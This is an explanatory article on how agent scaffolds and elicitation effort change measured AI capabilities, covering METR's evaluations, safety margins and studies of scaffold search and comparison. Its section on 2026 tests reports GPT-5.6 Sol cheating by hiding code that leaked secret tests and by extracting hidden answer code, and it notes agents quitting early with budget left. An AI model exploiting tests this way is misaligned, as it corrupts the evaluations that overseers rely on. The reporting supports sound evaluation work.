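Post-training made a much larger difference than METR's later improvements.

| Change | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
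|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training, in the basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% | 30 ± 6% | 26 |
| METR's improvements, with the June 2023 version | 30 ± 6% | 38 ± 6% | 8 |

The 26-point gain comes from unrounded scores. METR found it comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold.

The gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and if the two were independent, the margin on their difference would be

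√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points

This check is rough because both agents did the same tasks, but it suggests the true gain from METR's improvements could have been anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. Even 16 points would be well below the gain from post-training.

METR ran the same model in two scaffolds built by others, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and LangChain's version of ReAct, and both solved noticeably fewer tasks than the basic scaffold. The LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR gave it the basic scaffold's code for shortening long output and stopping commands that ran too long. METR interprets these results to mean that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. METR couldn't include Reflexion, which needs feedback after each submission, because the tasks allowed only one submission.

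The results mix the effects of training and scaffolding. The most elaborate scaffold contains a reward model that METR fine-tuned, so part of the 8 points may come from training. The chat scaffold relies on function calling, which OpenAI had trained the June version to use. METR also didn't run the base model in the better scaffolds, so the 26 points measure post-training in a simple scaffold, and the 8 points measure further work on an already post-trained model. Better tools might have helped the base model more, or it might have been unable to use them.

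The two efforts also differed greatly in size. OpenAI could change all of GPT-4's weights and had a strong commercial reason to improve the model. METR was a small nonprofit that could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service but had no access to the weights. It reports "nontrivial effort" on its agents, but the experiment can't show what a company could have achieved by spending as much on scaffolds as OpenAI did on post-training.

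### Reasons the estimates may be too high or too low

METR gives two reasons why it may have overestimated the gains. First, it chose tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for its agents. For some task families, it tried a few tasks with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent solved something. This makes differences between agents of about that ability look larger than they would on a wider range of tasks. Second, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. With more work, the base model would probably have scored above 5%, and the gain from post-training would have been smaller.

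Other choices could have made the estimates too low. OpenAI's fine-tuning service could only train the model to imitate examples, and it probably adjusted only a small part of the network. METR didn't try several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Few of the tasks were closely related to dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to develop those abilities, which would leave others more room to improve them.

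The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is also biased, because METR developed its techniques mainly for GPT-4 and then reused them for the older model. With equal attention, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better, which would have narrowed the gap between the two models. The gain from post-training would then be larger than that gap.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once its model has been competently fine-tuned to act as one. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

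### A margin for what others might elicit

The experiment was meant to help with a problem in safety testing. A developer may release a model after finding that it can't do something dangerous, but the same model may later be made more capable. Thieves who stole the weights could fine-tune them, and the developer might improve the model before the next round of tests. METR's example protocol therefore suggests adding a safety margin to the measured result, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how large that margin should be.

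An evaluator who tested only the base model in the basic scaffold would have measured 5%. METR eventually got 38% from a model with the same pretraining, so the elicitation gap was at least 33 points. If the evaluator had tested the June version in the same scaffold, the gap would have been at least 8 points. METR advises evaluators to fine-tune a model for following instructions and basic agency before they test it. In its guide to evaluating autonomy, METR says the 2024 results should be used only for "very approximate estimates" of what more elicitation would achieve.

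A margin in percentage points also depends on the tasks. Reading the failed attempts can give an evaluator a more specific idea of what further work might achieve, and METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easy they would be to fix.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
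| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and count what remains as failures |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and 15 of its failures are spurious. If the evaluator counts those 15 as successes, the success rate is 55%, which is closer to what a determined user could get from the model.

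Evaluators do most of the repair work on a set of practice tasks. They look for the most important causes of failure and try to remove them with training or a better scaffold. They may stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. The final test uses different tasks, so that a fix tailored to the practice tasks doesn't inflate the score.

To decide whether a habit is spurious, the evaluator asks whether an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. The mistakes should also recur and mostly go in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are has a simple bias that a little training could remove. If its estimates err in both directions, the problem is probably not spurious.

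At the end, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR also considers it a warning sign if excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, because a developer who wants a model to look safe has a reason to discard its successes.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether some kinds of failure are easier to fix than others.

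### o1-preview and the origin of Triframe

METR faced this problem in September 2024, when it tested o1-preview before its release. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the test. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length before answering. METR received an early version on 26 August and the model itself on 3 September, and continued testing until 9 September.

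In a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than other public models. It had trouble using tools and responding to what they returned, though it seemed better than public models at making plans and writing code in one go. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths, so that o1-preview advised other models and the scaffold chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent did about as well as the best public model in METR's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in the usual scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

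A few days of scaffold work moved o1-preview from below the other public models to level with the best of them. Other models did part of the work in the adapted scaffold, so the improvement can't be credited to o1-preview alone. This result is compatible with the 2024 experiment, whose conclusion applied to models that had already been trained well to act as agents. o1-preview's difficulties with tools suggest that its training had improved its reasoning more than its ability to act.

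According to OpenAI, METR could not confidently estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. Many failures still looked fixable, and only a small share seemed to reflect a fundamental limitation. METR expected that a little fine-tuning or more computation per task would raise the results further.

METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview and went on to use it with other reasoning models. Before every action, the scaffold takes three steps:

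1. An advisor, which is a separate call to a model, suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, running in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest rating.

In the example of the failing discount test, one actor might propose rewriting the whole function and another might propose opening the file first. The raters can reject the rewrite before it changes anything. Ordinary ReAct would execute whichever action the model produced and could respond only to the result. Using actors and raters requires several model calls for every action.

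### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

By 2026 METR made most of its time horizon measurements with Triframe or ReAct. Sceptics asked whether Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had optimised for their own models, would give longer horizons. In February 2026 METR tested this with one model from each maker.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold | ReAct | Triframe |
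| The company's scaffold | Claude Code | Codex |
| Token budget per attempt | 8 million | 16 million |
| Bootstrap samples in which the company's scaffold won | 50.7% | 14.5% |

A bootstrap sample is a new set of results drawn at random, with repetition, from the original ones. Calculating both time horizons on many such samples shows how often one scaffold would come out ahead if the tasks and runs had been somewhat different. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code and ReAct came out ahead about equally often. For GPT-5, Triframe was usually ahead, but not often enough for the difference to be statistically significant. The percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is.

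In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 had done better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each company's scaffold with whichever of its own two had worked better for that company's model.

METR made small changes to the commercial scaffolds, adding messages about how many tokens were left and making the scaffolds retry requests that timed out. It read the attempts in which these scaffolds did much worse than its own. In some, the scoring program had rejected a correct answer because of an extra space or line break, and METR corrected those scores. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

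The token budget could have limited Claude Code's performance. To check, METR calculated what the time horizon would have been at every smaller budget, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. METR then repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed in the preliminary results.

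Some of the failures came from a mismatch between the scaffolds and the test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user who didn't exist, offering, for example, to commit its changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of the queries in an automated script that didn't print the results.

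In its guidelines, METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures, such as an agent waiting for a user's confirmation or giving up with budget left. METR acknowledges that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were "still rough around the edges" and that a prompt against giving up early might moderately improve their results. The test therefore compares the products almost as they are, rather than the best agents one could build from them.

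GPT-5 may also have been the wrong model to test with Codex, because OpenAI offered a variant, GPT-5-Codex, that might use the scaffold much better. METR chose GPT-5 to make the comparison with Triframe more direct, and thought it unlikely that the variant would have more than doubled the time horizon.

An earlier test with another specialised model supports that doubt. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own, although OpenAI had trained the model to work with compaction. The comparison is approximate because METR couldn't run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR also suspected Codex suits slightly different ways of working, and had spent much less time refining the scaffold with compaction.

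### Whether METR underestimates agents

Critics object that people don't use these models in METR's scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their products than METR has put into ReAct or Triframe, and many programmers credit those products with much of the progress in coding agents during 2025. If the critics are right, METR's time horizons understate what agents can already do. People use these figures to judge risk, and for that purpose underestimating agents is more dangerous than overestimating them.

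METR replies that it measured no major advantage for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4 in 2025, or with Opus 4.5 in 2026. It adds that people using these products usually correct the agent as it works, whereas METR's tests allow no human input. A scaffold can make this cooperation much more productive without helping an agent that works alone. Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026) offers some outside support, finding no clear average advantage for the companies' own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

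This reply answers the specific claim about Claude Code and Codex better than the general claim that METR underestimates agents. Finding no significant difference between two scaffolds doesn't show that both are close to the best possible one. The o1-preview test shows that a model can look weak until someone finds a scaffold that suits it. METR's measurements also cover only self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scaffolds may matter more in work where models have had less training.

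In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. It ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, with slightly different scaffolds and prompts. The comparison gives some idea of how much ordinary differences between scaffolds matter.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
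| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR considers this reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but the effect was small and wasn't very robust. On METR's newer set of tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

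How much an underestimate matters depends on what the estimate is used for. METR estimates that the time horizons of leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If a better scaffold doubled every model's horizon, METR's figures would be a little over four months behind, but the growth rate would be the same. That error could be acceptable to someone studying the long-term trend, but it might not be to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the model could be above a danger threshold while its measured score is below it.

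### Cheating in the tests of 2026

METR no longer limits itself to scaffolds it designed. By May 2026, it was using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model, from candidates that included Claude Code and Codex. It then made adjustments for spurious failures before running the main test, much as its guidelines recommend.

Cheating soon seemed a bigger problem than the choice of scaffold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

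The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts, as Buntz reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The middle one has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. How METR counted cheating had mattered far less seven months earlier, when counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

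In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Scaffolds may add to the difficulty, since METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. The same model could then have different time horizons in two scaffolds even if it were equally able to solve the tasks honestly in both.

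## How much further work on a scaffold adds

METR's further work on its GPT-4 scaffold added about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Other groups have compared a simple scaffold with a more elaborate one, using the same model for both, and found differences from 0 to 29 points. Much of this spread comes from how good the simple scaffold was and how much extra computation the elaborate one used.

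### Converting a gain into training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because five points on a coding test may be harder to achieve than five points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose training a model takes an amount of computation C, and a better scaffold then raises its score from p to p*. If a similar model without that scaffold would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

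compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helps as much on that benchmark as five times more training compute would.

Their worked example of a scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which tries several actions at each step, estimates how promising each one is and explores the best ones further. On HumanEval's short Python exercises, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4, which had only a few solved examples in its prompt. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS generates five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per candidate, so it can take up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one.

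A second estimate, for HotpotQA, is much less reliable because it assumes a trend based on only two models. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting, so Davidson and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct (71 versus 32), a gain equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, which took part in the study, gives a range in a summary with the same title: the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more compute for less than 1% of the training cost. This range is weak evidence about scaffolds in particular, because it also covers tool use, prompting, choosing among answers and fine-tuning on better data, and LATS was the only scaffold whose gain Davidson and colleagues could estimate. The 1% excludes running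 costs, which rose by up to about a hundredfold for some techniques.

The measure is undefined for the tasks where scaffolds matter most. No amount of training lets a model without tools run a program or open a web page, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds in such cases, but found little data for this. A high gain can also mean only that extra training compute barely improves scores on a particular benchmark. One of their fits gives a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning plus majority voting on competition mathematics, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

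The gain may also change with model size. Inventors of a technique tend to report benchmarks where it does well. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from chain-of-thought prompting when they recalculated it with newer models. They also expect diminishing returns from combining techniques, so two tenfold gains would probably combine to less than a hundredfold gain.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and at 62%

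*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports an unusually large gap between scaffolds for a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the model, a difference of 29 percentage points, or 88% in relative terms.

Their scaffold gave the model a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It allowed one attempt of at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window filled. The prompt listed five steps, from finding the bug to submitting the finished work. The best scaffolds on public leaderboards typically offer more tools or use more computation, for example by making several attempts and choosing one. They often also have separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying.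 Some of the 29 points therefore came from extra computation and from knowledge of the benchmark.

The low score may also reflect a weak starting point. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, describes 48.6% as similar to the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that comparison is right, about half of the gap is between the simple scaffold's score and a fairly ordinary one.

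Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated both trends to January 2026 and forecast 54% for simple scaffolds and 87% for the best ones. The best reported score in February 2026 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast. But Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 74% in mini-SWE-agent's plain loop, 20 points above the forecast for simple scaffolds. The gap between the best and simple scaffolds was therefore about 7 points instead of the forecast 33, although the two scores come from different models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress because their method ignored the new training for long reasoning.

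UK AISI saw a similar narrowing. On SWE-bench, the best agents' lead over the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent was largest in late 2024, at "almost 40%". This is probably a relative gain. If the best agent solved 62.2%, a relative gain of 40% would put the simple agent at about 44%, a gap of about 18 points. A gap of 40 points would put it at about 22%, well below even the 33% that Pimpale and colleagues measured.

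Historically, the newest model in the simple agent had not matched the best agent built on the previous generation of models. The two later converged, and UK AISI couldn't tell why. Scaffolds may have become less important, the benchmark may have had little room left for improvement, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

UK AISI also measured how much two weeks of work on a scaffold could add in cybersecurity. Its researchers improved the shell tool, the prompts and the way the agent handled long tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed. The report is unclear about whether the researchers measured these gains on the same tasks they had used to improve the scaffold. If they did,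 the gains on new tasks could be smaller.

### Letting a program improve the scaffold

Most of this work consists of reading failed attempts and changing a prompt or a tool, which a model can also do. An automated search repeats a loop like this:

```
best = starting scaffold
repeat N times:
    attempts = run the agent with best on the search tasks
    candidate = have a model read attempts and edit best
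    if candidate scores higher than best on the search tasks:
        best = candidate
```

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The main danger is overfitting, in which the search finds changes that help only on the tasks it uses. The search can also keep a change that scored well by luck. With 50 tasks and one run of each, a score near 54% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of several equally good scaffolds will look like an improvement. A fair test therefore needs tasks that the search has never used.

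*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessCompass, a search program designed to reduce overfitting. It starts from a scaffold with only a shell and a short prompt. After each round, it asks the agent how the scaffold hindered it on the failed tasks, first without telling it that the attempt failed and then after telling it. It discards any complaint that the trajectory doesn't support.

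The program then creates two new versions of the scaffold. In one it may change only executable parts, such as tools and subagents, and in the other only guidance, such as prompts and memory. It runs both, keeps the better one and adds compatible changes from the other. Every change must be general, so an instruction to extend one particular formatting function would not qualify, but a rule for deciding whether to repair a shared function or only the code that calls it would.

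The search used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and left the other 450 for testing. Zhang and colleagues compared HarnessCompass with an earlier search program, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). They also tested the scaffold that HarnessCompass had developed with GPT-5.4 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without changing it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and scaffold | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
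|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, starting scaffold | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.4, AHE after 20 rounds | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4, HarnessCompass after 5 rounds | 66.0 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, starting scaffold | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HarnessCompass scaffold from GPT-5.4 | 76.0 | 73.6 |

AHE gained 9 points on the search tasks but only 3.1 on the held-out tasks, about a third as much. HarnessCompass gained 12 points on the search tasks and 8.8 on the held-out tasks. Its scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on all 500 problems from 70.0% to 73.8%. The evidence that the scaffold helps Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than the evidence that it helps GPT-5.4, because the gain is only 3.8 points and the standard error of a difference between two scores on 450 tasks is about 3 points.

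Zhang and colleagues also saw overfitting when they added the parts of HarnessCompass one at a time. With only the rule that changes must be general, the program scored 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the held-out tasks. Adding the agent's complaints raised the search score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. Merging the two versions after each round raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

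In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran AHE on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select a scaffold and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average stayed at 63.2%, though a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points.

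Wang and colleagues also asked whether repeated attempts would have been a better use of the computation. Without access to the tests, running the original scaffold five times and letting the model choose an answer raised the average score on all 89 tasks from 68.2% to 72.3%. A search with a comparable budget gave 67.4%. When both methods could use the tests to pick out a successful attempt, repeated attempts solved 82.0% and the search 79.0%. Earlier studies had usually left out this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues don't make it either. A search has the advantage that people can reuse its scaffold on any number of later tasks, whereas repeated attempts need extra computation on every task.

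The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues tested AHE, which also gained little on held-out tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. They also let the models reason at length, while Zhang and colleagues turned extended reasoning off. A scaffold that makes an agent check its work may add less if the model already checks it while reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve, so the scaffold causes few of the remaining failures.

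An agent that could revise its scaffold during a game scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 than an agent with the same budget but a fixed scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the agent must discover the rules by playing. The score reflects how much of a game the agent completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
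| Agent can revise its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also revise its skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

For example, the agents wrote tools to compare successive frames and mark routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. Gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, where the agents started with Claude Code or Codex. Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9. These games have unfamiliar rules and return detailed feedback, so the agent has much to learn and can tell whether a change helped. But the changes suit a single game, and the experiment doesn't show that the finished scaffold would help with another.

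### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Companies revise their scaffolds constantly, so comparing successive releases can test how much ordinary development work adds. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, which averaged ten releases a week. They ran 35 successive versions with the same open-weight Qwen model, twice on each of the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

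Across the 35 versions, the success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (a rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, p = 0.23). It ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest versions scored highest. Some of this variation was chance. Two runs of the same version disagreed on 12.3% of problems, which gives each version's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. If all 35 versions were equally good, chance alone would typically spread their scores over about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

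Token use rose much more clearly. The first nine versions used about 391,000 tokens per problem and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%. Later versions started with prompts and tool descriptions about 8% longer, resent that text on every turn, and took 18% more turns. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented tool output, increased token use by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. The project's automatic tests passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how well the agent performed.

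Releases that consisted mostly of new features did tend to have higher success rates, though they also used more tokens. Another update more than doubled token use, but success rose from 26% to 33%. Many changes, such as translating the interface, also had purposes that a bug-fixing benchmark can't measure. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may have put later versions at a disadvantage, since they took more turns. The study also used only one fairly small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the new features.

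### When the returns are large and when they vanish

Further work on a scaffold helps most when it fixes a fault that blocks something the model can already do. Dettmers (2026), in *building open coding agent sera*, describes small open-weight models that solved no problems because they got function names slightly wrong in their tool calls. Matching each name to the closest existing function raised the success rate to 7%. Adding the closing tags that the models sometimes left out raised it to 14%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an even larger gain, though mostly because the first setup was so bad. A coding scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

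A tight limit on context can have a similar effect. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per problem. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43 for the first. The same changes helped three other models without further adjustment. Most current agents have far larger windows, which would take much longer to fill.

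Agents can also stop while they still have room to improve. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. It had a budget for getting scores from the judge, and the larger the budget, the larger the share it left unspent. Two changes together roughly doubled its results at every budget. Its own instructions now included advice on how to experiment and a statement that a near-perfect score was possible. The scaffold also replaced the agent whenever it tried to submit, using a fresh copy that received a summary and all the earlier results.

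Simply forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold required it to spend 95% of the budget, it used up the remainder retesting old prompts in large batches. When the scaffold instructed it to work harder, it wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further, with more than half of the budget left on average. Where the scaffold did improve results, some of the gain came from information that a real user might not have. With GPT-5.5, telling the agent that a near-perfect score was possible was alone enough to raise the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

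Further work on a scaffold stops helping once the scaffold lets the model do what it can and the remaining failures come from the model. More training may still help, as it did for the small travel-planning models whose plans were poor. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) tested four models on 58 chains of successive coding requests, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three fuller scaffolds, including Codex. None of the fuller scaffolds raised any model's success rate, and five of the 12 combinations of model and scaffold did significantly worse. When a model failed a chain in both mini-SWE-agent and a fuller scaffold, it first failed at the same request more than half the time. GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it was supposed to keep passing in 36% to 62% of chains in the fuller scaffolds, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

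## The same model under different scaffolds

Moving a model from Claude Code to OpenCode changes its prompts, tools, context management and stopping rules at once. In 2026, several groups measured the effect of such swaps by running the same models in complete, existing scaffolds. The gaps they report range from about one percentage point to more than 40. The largest mostly involve a missing tool, a faulty connection or an agent that never submits an answer.

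### Splitting the variation in scores

A swap can help one model and hurt another, and scores also differ between identical runs. Suppose two models each run twice in each of two scaffolds, with these percentages of tasks solved:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 and 68 (average 70) | 60 and 56 (average 58) | 64 |
| Model B | 44 and 40 (average 42) | 48 and 44 (average 46) | 44 |
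| Scaffold's average | 56 | 52 | 54 |

Each score is a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun noise

For model A's first run in scaffold X, this gives 72 = 54 + 10 + 2 + 4 + 2. Model A averages 10 points above the overall average of 54 and scaffold X averages 2 points above it, which together predict 66. The pair averages 70, and the extra 4 points are the interaction, which measures how well this model and scaffold suit each other. The last 2 points are rerun noise, the difference between this run's score and the pair's average.

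To compare the parts, one squares each of them and adds up the squares over all eight runs. The model effects give 800, the scaffold effects 32, the interactions 128 and the rerun noise 32, for a total of 992. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define the scaffold share as

scaffold share = (SS_scaffold + SS_interaction) / SS_total

where SS is a sum of squares. In the example it is 160/992, or about 16%. The scaffold effect alone accounts for only 3%, because X beats Y by just 4 points on average. That average hides a loss of 12 points for model A and a gain of 4 for model B when they move from X to Y. The interaction depends just as much on the model, so a model share defined the same way would be 94%, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

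Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, repeating each task three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation overall, and for 40% on questions about long patient histories. On clinical data workflows, where few attempts succeeded, rerun noise accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

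Such shares apply only to the models and scaffolds tested. On the patient-history questions, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold when all five models were included, but less when only the three models in the main results were. Adding one very weak model to a study raises the share attributed to the choice of model, even if the scaffolds stay the same.

### Harbor's 54 benchmarks

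*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. Harbor is software that runs many agents on many benchmarks through a common interface. Every model ran both in Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a shell, and in its maker's own scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI). Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task three times.

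Shi and colleagues then fitted the equation

score = baseline + model effect + scaffold effect + benchmark effect + error

in which the benchmark effect allows for differences in difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects ran from −0.216 for GPT-5 nano to +0.235 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a range of 0.451. The scaffold effects ran from −0.042 for Terminus-2 to +0.045 for Codex, a range of 0.087. The range for models is 5.2 times the range for scaffolds.

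The scaffold range reflects a single comparison. Codex ran only OpenAI's models, so 0.087 is those three models' average gain from moving from Terminus-2 to Codex. Likewise, the Claude models gained 0.042 in Claude Code and the Gemini models 0.005 in Gemini CLI. Terminus-2 has no image or web tools, which may explain part of these gains.

The model range is wide largely because GPT-5 nano is far weaker than the rest. Across the leading models from each company in the test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), the range is only 0.106, about 1.2 times the range for scaffolds. The ratio of 5.2 therefore applies to a choice between large and very small models. For someone choosing among the leading models, the scaffold could matter nearly as much as the model. The equation also has no interaction term, so it can't show whether some models suit a scaffold better than others.

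### Swapping a scaffold or running it again

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han compared the effect of switching scaffolds with that of rerunning the same scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. For each pair of runs, they counted the problems solved in only one of the two. They also measured how much the edited files overlapped, on a scale where 1 means both attempts edited exactly the same files.

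| Difference between the two runs | Outcomes that changed (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

Swapping the scaffold changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same one. The scaffolds also didn't seem to have their own sets of problems that they reliably solved. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which, in both runs, one scaffold in a pair solved a problem and the other failed. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five of those cases, and the successful scaffold changed between runs in the other seven.

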